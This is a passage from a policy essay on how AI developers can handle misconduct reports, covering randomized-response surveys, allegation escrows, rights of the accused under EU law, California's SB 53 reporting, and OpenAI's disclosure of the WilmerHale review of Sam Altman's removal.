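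Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested hard garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). They worked with its human resources department to survey 2,245 workers by phone, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. They randomly assigned the workers to nine groups, which received different combinations of survey techniques. The questions covered threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by the worker's direct supervisor, the researchers explain on VoxDev.

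The table uses figures from a later version of the paper by Boudreau and colleagues. The last column applies the increase to the rate under direct questions.

| Behaviour | Rate when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 7% |

The increase was much larger for physical and sexual harassment than for threats, perhaps because workers had more to fear from reporting them. Building rapport with workers before questioning them had no significant effect overall. Leaving out which team a worker belonged to didn't significantly increase reporting either, and it prevented the researchers from calculating figures for each team.

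Random assignment makes it likely that the technique caused the increase. The experiment can't show that every extra "yes" was true, because nobody had an independent record of the harassment. Some workers may also have stayed silent despite the protection, in which case the real rates were higher still.

Boudreau and colleagues found that harassment wasn't limited to a minority of managers and that victims were often isolated in their teams. Both results pose problems for an escrow. If only one person on a team has been harassed, a second report may never come from that team, although someone from the manager's previous team or another part of the company might file one.

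Hard garbling estimates how often something happens but doesn't identify an offender, and an investigator can't follow up a recorded "yes" without destroying the protection. It also works badly for small groups. If everyone in a team of ten answered no and each answer had a 20% chance of being changed, there would be a 62% chance of two or more recorded "yes" answers. In a company of 1,000 people with a true rate of 10%, by contrast, the estimate would usually fall within about three percentage points of that rate.

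An AI developer could therefore run this kind of survey across the whole company once a year and compare the result with the case register. If the survey suggested that 100 people had seen a waiver and the register contained two, the board would know that most of what staff saw wasn't reaching compliance. It couldn't treat the 100 answers as 100 waivers, since several people may have seen the same one. Engineers in California may not trust their employer's software to the same degree as garment workers in Bangladesh, so the size of the effect may not be the same.

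### A first report that waits

An escrow can keep a real danger hidden. In the earlier example, where one person causes six incidents and each has a 0.3 probability of being reported, there was a 30% chance of exactly one report. Compliance could read that report in a register, but an escrow that requires two reports would never release it.

The table shows the chance that enough reports arrive to open an escrow, assuming the same six incidents. A threshold of one report corresponds to an ordinary channel.

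| Reports needed | Each incident reported with probability 0.3 | With probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 58% | 89% |
| 3 | 26% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 11% |

An escrow that required two reports would need to raise each person's probability of reporting from 0.3 to about 0.5 to match the ordinary channel's chance of receiving any report. That is possible if fear of being first keeps people quiet. The two reports would also arrive together, which makes them harder to dismiss. But requiring more than two quickly becomes impractical.

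Waiting is a particularly bad idea when colleagues are already using an untested model. The engineer should be able to report that to compliance at once, even if she leaves her manager's name in escrow. Waiting may also weaken her legal protection, because whistleblower laws generally protect people who have disclosed a problem to their employer or the authorities, and a sealed report may not count as a disclosure to either. An escrow could reduce both problems by sending the reporter a reminder every few months that her report is still sealed, with an option to release it.

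### Small teams and false reports

Encryption protects the engineer's report only until someone opens it. After that, as with any anonymous report, its contents can identify her if her team is small. A lawyer outside the company could read the matched reports first and warn each reporter about details that could identify them before either agrees to share anything with the employer.

Two people can also agree to make false reports about a manager they dislike. Their reports could still appear independent, which is the reason Arun and colleagues give for treating sealed allegations as more credible. Callisto relies on invitations and lawyers' judgement to catch malicious users. Arun and colleagues' system ties every report to a real identity and reveals that identity to the authority that receives the matched reports, so false reporters would risk being caught.

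This also discourages the accused from testing the system. A manager who wanted to know whether anyone had complained could ask a friend to file a report about him and see whether it opened. If it did, the friend's name would be revealed along with the others. But the manager would still have opened the genuine report early, and the risk of exposure deters the friend only if the friend has something to lose.

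Investigators can catch false reports about waived tests by checking both reports against the system logs. For reports about private conversations, they would have to ask each reporter separately for details the other couldn't have supplied, and give the accused a fair chance to answer.

### Concerns without a culprit

Three researchers might each worry that a new model's safeguards are too weak, without knowing who approved the safeguards. Callisto's design can't match their reports because it needs that person's email address, phone number or profile.

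Reports are easier to link in a case register if each entry records the model, the test and the decision as well as any person involved. The company could number each model version and launch decision and ask reporters to choose from a list. An escrow could in principle calculate its matching tag from the same number. But a widely shared concern about a major launch might then produce dozens of matching reports within a day, and staff would probably do better to discuss it openly.

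People may also report the same problem without naming the same person. The engineer names her manager, the researcher names the vice president who set the deadline, and the contractor knows only the model's name. An escrow that compares names would treat these as three unrelated reports. A compliance officer with access to the register could look up who approved each test and see that all three reports involve the same manager.

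## How can the accused be protected without hiding the outcome?

After a compliance officer links three reports to one manager, she has to decide who else should learn his name. The manager needs to know enough about the allegations to defend himself. The engineer wants to know whether her report achieved anything, and the people who will work for him next also have an interest in the outcome. A company can meet most of these needs by keeping his name confidential during the investigation, then telling different people different amounts about the result.

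### Why the accused needs confidentiality

The engineer may be wrong. Her manager may have skipped the usual test because the safety team had approved a stricter one, in a document she couldn't open. She would then have reported him in good faith even though he had done nothing wrong. If compliance had announced his name on the day she reported him, some colleagues would remember the accusation without ever learning that it was mistaken.

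Many formal investigations end without proof. The University of California, for example, substantiated 11 of the 34 faculty cases it formally investigated. The other 23 allegations weren't necessarily false, since investigators often can't establish what happened in private. But if the university had named the accused in every case at the outset, it would have publicly accused people in 23 cases it never proved.

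Exposure is also a punishment, and nobody decides how severe it should be. A manager whose name circulates may lose a promotion or a job offer before anyone has read the test logs, even if the breach turns out to be minor.

Publicity can also spoil the investigation and expose the engineer who made the complaint. A manager who hears about the complaint too early can delete messages or agree on a story with his deputy. Witnesses may repeat what they heard from colleagues instead of what they saw.

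Protecting the accused may also encourage people to report. The engineer might like her manager and want the test to be run without ruining his career. An allegation escrow also gives him some protection, because a lone report stays sealed.

### What secrecy costs

If compliance tells the engineer only that it has resolved the matter, she can't know whether the company disciplined her manager, cleared him or ignored her. If she then sees him approve the next launch, she may decide that reporting is pointless and tell her colleagues so. One sentence about the stricter test would prevent this and also help the manager.

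Hiding the outcome also leaves colleagues without a warning. Somebody who joins the manager's next project won't know to check whether the tests took place. The harm is greater in harassment cases, where a junior researcher may agree to travel with a man without knowing that the company has already disciplined him for harassing someone else.

Companies can also use confidentiality to protect powerful people, or themselves. Martin Philbert kept being promoted at the University of Michigan despite the allegations against him. A company can check for this by asking whether it would keep the same facts secret if the accused were a junior engineer. It can also ask the accused whether he objects to disclosure. A manager whom investigators have cleared may want everyone to know. If he does and the company still refuses to disclose the outcome, it is probably protecting something other than his privacy.

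### The accused's rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to ensure that people accused in reports have the presumption of innocence, an effective remedy, a fair trial and the right to defend themselves, which includes being heard and seeing their file. Member states may treat people who make reports more generously than the Directive requires, but not at the expense of these rights.

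How these rights apply inside a company is less clear. The Directive ties them to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees the presumption of innocence in criminal proceedings, as the EU's rights agency, FRA, explains in *Presumption of innocence* (2021), but a meeting with a compliance officer is not a criminal proceeding. The Directive doesn't specify when a company must notify the accused or how much of the file he may see before it decides, so both depend largely on national law and company policy.

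The Directive protects the accused's identity less strictly than the reporter's. A company generally needs the reporter's explicit consent before it reveals who she is to anyone beyond the staff who handle reports, but the accused has no such veto. The channel must keep his name from unauthorised staff, and public authorities must protect his identity during their investigations, though the Directive doesn't explicitly require them to protect it afterwards. Countries must penalise people who reveal a reporter's identity, but the Directive doesn't require them to penalise people who reveal the accused's. This difference is sensible because a reporter may face retaliation long after a case closes, while a finding of misconduct can give other people a legitimate reason to know about it.

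These rights can conflict if the accused says he cannot defend himself without knowing who complained. The Directive allows the reporter's identity to be disclosed in an official investigation or court case if the law requires it and the requirement is necessary and proportionate. Protecting the accused's defence can be one reason. The reporter must normally be told first. The exception doesn't cover a purely internal investigation, so a company can't invoke it just because a manager wants to know who complained.

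An engineer reported for approving a model can answer the complaint without knowing who made it. Compliance can copy the test logs, show him the relevant entries and ask why he approved the model. A complaint about a remark in a private meeting is harder to handle, because the details the accused needs to answer it may reveal who complained. Compliance should warn the reporter about this before it speaks to the accused.

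Countries must also penalise people who knowingly make false reports, and provide for compensation for any damage those reports cause. The engineer would not face these penalties for an honest mistake.

The Directive applies the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to the handling of reports. Companies must not collect personal data that is clearly irrelevant to a report, and must delete any they collect by accident. If the engineer mentions her manager's divorce, for example, the company should remove that detail from the file. The GDPR also generally lets people request the data a company holds about them. That could include an entry in a case register, although the company would have to remove anything that identifies the reporter.

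The Directive's definition of the accused includes companies as well as individuals, so a national authority that investigates an AI developer after a report may have to keep the developer's name confidential until the investigation ends.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise the accused

OpenAI promises to handle misconduct reports in a way that is "fair to complainants and subjects". Its investigators interview "those involved", which presumably includes the accused. But the policy contains no explicit promise to tell the accused what the allegation is, show them the evidence or hear their answer before the investigator and a manager decide the outcome. The terms for EU countries omit the rights in Article 22, though they add protection for the reporter's identity and a reference to the GDPR. Staff in the EU would still have whatever rights their national law gives them.

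If OpenAI treats the engineer's report as a safety concern, her manager may never hear that she complained about his decision. This spares him an ordeal, but the log could then contain only her side of the story. He should be able to add his side if the entry names him.

OpenAI says it will tell reporters about the outcome "as transparently as we can while still protecting privacy and legal obligations". Compliance could use this wording to justify telling a reporter nearly everything or nearly nothing. The promise would be more useful if it included a short list of things every reporter will learn, such as whether the investigator upheld the allegation and whether the company fixed the problem. This would not reveal much about the accused.

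Outsiders know less about how Anthropic treats the accused. Anthropic's published summary of its February 2026 revision doesn't mention them. The company hasn't published its policies on other misconduct, so outsiders can't check what it promises an employee accused of harassment.

An engineer's informal question to compliance may imply that a manager did something wrong, and the manager may never get a chance to respond. Notes of informal conversations raise the same fairness problem. If compliance records the manager's name, it should either tell him when it is safe to do so or delete the entry after a fixed period.

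### Seniority, findings and public danger

A chief executive can do more damage than a junior engineer, has power over the witnesses' careers and can answer his critics in public. These are real arguments for giving him less protection, but a false accusation against him is also more valuable to a rival company, and journalists will repeat it widely. His rank is not evidence of guilt or innocence. Seniority is therefore a good reason to send the report straight to the directors, hire an outside investigator and publish more if the investigator upholds the allegation, but not to publish the allegation before then.

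A finding changes much more, because by then the accused has had a chance to answer and the risk of disgracing an innocent person is lower. If nine out of ten findings are correct, a company that names 20 people will still name two of them wrongly on average. An appeal before disclosure would catch some of these mistakes. The company should also consider how serious the misconduct was, because a manager who filed a test report two days late doesn't deserve to be named to the whole industry.

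Public danger is the most urgent argument for disclosure, but it usually concerns the model rather than the accused manager. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but the law doesn't require it to cover who was responsible.

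The engineer's company could similarly stop all use of the untested model on the afternoon she reports it, and tell everyone why, without naming her manager. It would need to name him early only if he himself were the danger. For example, if he had copied a model's weights and was about to start work at another company, the police might need his name before the investigators had finished.

### Who should learn what, and when

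The table shows what a company could reasonably disclose at each stage of a case like the engineer's. The last column applies only if the investigator has substantiated the allegation and any appeal is over.

| Audience | At receipt | During the investigation | After a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Acknowledgement and a contact | Progress and expected timing | The finding, the fix and whether discipline followed |
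| Accused | Nothing until the evidence is safe | The allegation and evidence, without the reporter's name where possible | The finding, reasons and penalty |
| Board | Serious reports, with names if they concern executives | Delays and any interference | Serious findings with names, and any earlier reports |
| Regulator | Any danger or incident the law requires the company to report | Evidence it is entitled to request | Breaches of law, with names where required |
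| Staff | Warnings about the model, without names | Changes to the warning | What went wrong and what changed |
| Next employer | Nothing | Nothing, except in an emergency | Serious misconduct, with the accused's response |
| Public | Serious dangers, without names | Confirmation of the investigation if the case is already public | Yearly figures, and names only for top executives or grave misconduct |

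The board needs an exception for accused officers and directors, whom California already lets companies leave out of the quarterly reports.

The most contested entry in the table is probably telling the reporter whether the accused was disciplined. A company can reasonably regard a warning or a pay cut as private. But the engineer can see that the company took her seriously without knowing the size of the pay cut. California law requires the monthly updates to cover "the actions taken" in response to a report. It makes no explicit exception for the accused's privacy, but it doesn't specify how much detail the updates must include.

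The European Union requires companies to tell reporters less than public authorities must. Within three months, a company need only tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. An authority must also tell the reporter the final outcome of its investigation, under procedures in national law. If a company's investigation took five months, the Directive would not explicitly require it to tell the reporter how it ended, so a good policy should promise that separately.

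If the company doesn't substantiate the allegation, it should give the accused a written statement of the result and tell everyone it interviewed that the case is over, since otherwise they may assume the allegation was true. It should also tell the reporter why the allegation failed, without implying that she lied if she was only mistaken.

An accused manager may resign before the investigator finishes. If the company then closes the case, he leaves with a clean record and his next employer can learn nothing about the case. Finishing the investigation without him is slower and less certain, but the company can still send him the evidence and invite him to reply.

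### The small-number problem

Leaving out a name may not hide who the person is. Suppose a company publishes that it substantiated one case of harassment in a team of six. An outsider who knows the team has a one in six chance of guessing the offender. An innocent team member can rule himself out, so his chance is one in five. If he also knows which colleague complained, it is one in four. He may narrow it further if he remembers that someone suddenly took two weeks off in March.

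A waived test is even easier to trace. If only the manager and his deputy had the authority to waive it, the one who didn't knows that the other did, and the rest of the team has only two people to suspect.

Withholding small numbers is not enough to protect the accused if readers can work them out from the other figures. Suppose a company with three divisions publishes a total of eight substantiated cases, with four in research and three in product, and withholds the figure for security because it is too small. Anyone can subtract four and three from eight and see that security had one. The company would have to withhold a second division's figure as well, or publish only the total.

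Even the total number of cases may be small. At the federal courts' rate of about two recorded claims a year for every 1,000 employees, an AI developer with 3,000 staff would receive about six a year. If it substantiated a third of them, it would have two cases to publish. Publishing only that total would not identify anyone to an outsider, but a breakdown by team, month and type of misconduct probably would.

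The best compromise is to publish yearly totals for the whole company and give breakdowns only for periods of several years. Staff then can't see whether their own division has a problem, so the directors, who have the authority to act, should receive the full figures, including names in serious cases.

### Ways to disclose outcomes

Publishing only aggregate case counts exposes the fewest people but gives staff the least information about what happened. If OpenAI announced that it had substantiated five cases in a year, staff couldn't tell whether these involved false expense claims or skipped safety tests. It would help to count AI safety cases separately and to report the number of open cases and the typical time to close one. Staff still couldn't tell whether the company had treated a vice president more gently than an engineer for the same breach.

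Anonymised case summaries are better for that. A company could write: "A manager allowed staff to use a model internally before a required safety test. We upheld the complaint, ran the test and disciplined the manager." The engineer would see that her report mattered, and other managers would learn that waiving a test has consequences. Her own team would recognise the case but probably know most of it already. Publishing summaries once a year, without dates or team names, would make it harder for everyone else to identify the people involved. Compliance could also let the reporter and the accused check the draft for details that could identify them.

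Summaries that leave out names don't conceal the identity of people with unique jobs. Readers can identify a chief executive from any honest description of what he did, so the company has to choose between naming him and publishing almost nothing.

Findings that name the accused warn colleagues clearly and make it hard for a company to protect a favourite. They also do the most damage if wrong, and may lead to a defamation claim. A company should reserve them for serious misconduct by people with a lot of power, and should publish the reasons and the accused's response with the name. OpenAI's October 2026 statement, which Financial Express reproduced, named the three dismissed researchers without giving details that readers could judge.

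A narrower option is to tell only future employers about the outcome. US hospitals check doctors against the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that includes disciplinary actions and malpractice payments. Under the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, aid organisations ask an applicant's previous employers about findings of sexual misconduct. AI developers could copy the aid scheme more easily because it needs no central database. A developer could ask an applicant's last employer whether it had substantiated serious misconduct by the applicant, and let the applicant respond before deciding whether to hire.

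Companies could use such a scheme to punish reporters. OpenAI lists disclosing confidential information as misconduct, so an employer might describe someone who had warned an outside expert as having a serious finding against her. The EU's Directive prohibits industry-wide blacklisting and negative references as forms of retaliation. A scheme for AI developers should therefore begin with findings of harassment, fraud and deliberate evasion of safety rules. If the accused had previously raised a concern, someone independent should review the finding before another company hears about it.

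An outside auditor could check how a company handles cases without telling the public who was involved. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that a company unwilling to publish its reporting policy could show it to an external auditor, who would say publicly whether it was good. This would be a modest improvement, but a company can have a good policy and not follow it. An auditor who read the case files could also check whether each accused person had a chance to reply, whether reporters learned the outcome and whether similar breaches led to similar penalties.

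The auditor could find a common problem by reading a sample of the files. If a company had 60 closed cases and had mishandled six, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the six about 92% of the time. If it had mishandled only one, perhaps to protect an executive, the chance would fall to 33%. The auditor should therefore read every complaint about a senior person and sample the rest.

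Even with an audit, staff still have to trust someone whom the company pays and who may want the contract again next year. This problem would be smaller if the board chose the auditor for a fixed term. The auditor should also publish figures for each check, since staff would learn little from a general statement of satisfaction.

### California's report from January 2027

California will soon try aggregated disclosure statewide. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about reports from covered employees, the staff responsible for managing the most serious risks. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a similar report about critical safety incidents.

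The Attorney General's report will cover only the employee reports that the Attorney General has reviewed. If the engineer used her company's anonymous channel and nobody passed her report on, it wouldn't appear. The figures can't show how many concerns AI developers receive, or what share they substantiate.

The Attorney General must also leave out of the report anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits. The list doesn't mention the accused. An accused manager on the safety team may be a covered employee himself and could benefit from the confidentiality protection, but an accused sales executive probably couldn't. In practice, the requirement to anonymise should protect both from being named.

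Small numbers will be a problem here too, because only a handful of companies are large enough for the law to require an anonymous channel. If the Attorney General reviewed three reports in a year and published the subject of each, people in the industry might recognise the company and perhaps the executive. But legislators would learn almost nothing if the Attorney General published only the number of reports.

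The Attorney General could publish how many of the employees had first used their company's internal channel, and how many of those had received a response. Even rough figures would be among the first public evidence of whether these channels work, and they would not identify anyone if the report combined all developers.

Journalists can't fill the gaps by requesting the original reports, because SB 53 exempts those reports from California's public records law. The state can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law doesn't require them to consider the reputation of an accused person whom nobody has investigated, but they could easily add that check themselves.

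### The review of Sam Altman's removal

OpenAI disclosed information about Altman in nearly the reverse of the table's order. Before he had a chance to answer, the board announced in November 2023 that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. When the investigation ended four months later, the company published only a short summary.

A special committee of OpenAI's board had hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without holding a full inquiry or giving him a chance to address their concerns. The lawyers concluded that the directors had the right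 to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The criticism of the procedure is fair. A chief executive, even one whom directors strongly suspect of misleading them, should hear the specific allegations and be able to reply. This might also have helped the directors, since staff could have judged the allegations alongside his answers. Even Mira Murati, whose later testimony was critical of Altman, said she had wanted him to stay and had pressed directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

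OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. The summary doesn't identify any statement or incident that damaged the directors' trust. It also omits what the executives who complained alleged and how Altman responded.

Some of its wording is hard to interpret. WilmerHale found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. This list omits statements to the board, which the directors had complained about. The firm also found that the November announcement "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. This may mean that the lawyers agreed Altman had not been candid, or only that the directors sincerely believed it.

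The phrase about removal is also ambiguous, because much bad conduct would not require a board to dismiss someone. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported in its text that Altman had been cleared of wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal, a much narrower claim than its headline. Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) put more emphasis on the loss of trust. Neither journalist could check the findings behind the summary.

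OpenAI had some good reasons to withhold the report. Only a few executives had worked closely enough with Altman to make the complaints, so readers might have identified them even without names. Witnesses may also have spoken to the lawyers on the understanding that their words would stay private. And if WilmerHale found a broken relationship and no misconduct, publishing every accusation would have been unfair to Altman.

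But those reasons justify removing names and quotations more than withholding every specific finding. The special committee belonged to the board that was about to give Altman back his seat, and it could decide what outsiders saw. Altman ran one of the world's most important AI companies, so staff and the public had a strong interest in knowing whether he had misled the people who oversaw him. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline the same day it published the summary. Employees deciding whether to use it had just seen how little the company would reveal about its most prominent case.

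Secrecy didn't protect Altman from the allegations for long either. In April 2026, Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised an article about memos by former colleagues that described "alleged deceptions and manipulations". Murati's testimony that he had misled her about bypassing a safety board followed a month later. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) called this perhaps the most striking part of her deposition. Even if her account is right, it doesn't contradict WilmerHale's finding about safety, because the directors may not have known about the episode or may not have based their decision on it.

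A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Altman won, but the case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, not his honesty with colleagues. If WilmerHale did examine those complaints and found them weak, he is worse off because OpenAI never said so.

WilmerHale's investigation of Philbert, by contrast, led to detailed public findings. The cases differ in important ways, since the firm found sexual harassment in Philbert's and reported no comparable finding about Altman. Still, the contrast suggests that the choice of what to publish was mostly the client's.

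OpenAI could have published a list of the main allegations, with WilmerHale's conclusion and Altman's response for each, and left out the witnesses' names. It could still do this for complaints that people have since made publicly. For example, Helen Toner has spoken under her own name about the launch of ChatGPT, so publishing WilmerHale's conclusion about it would not expose a confidential source.
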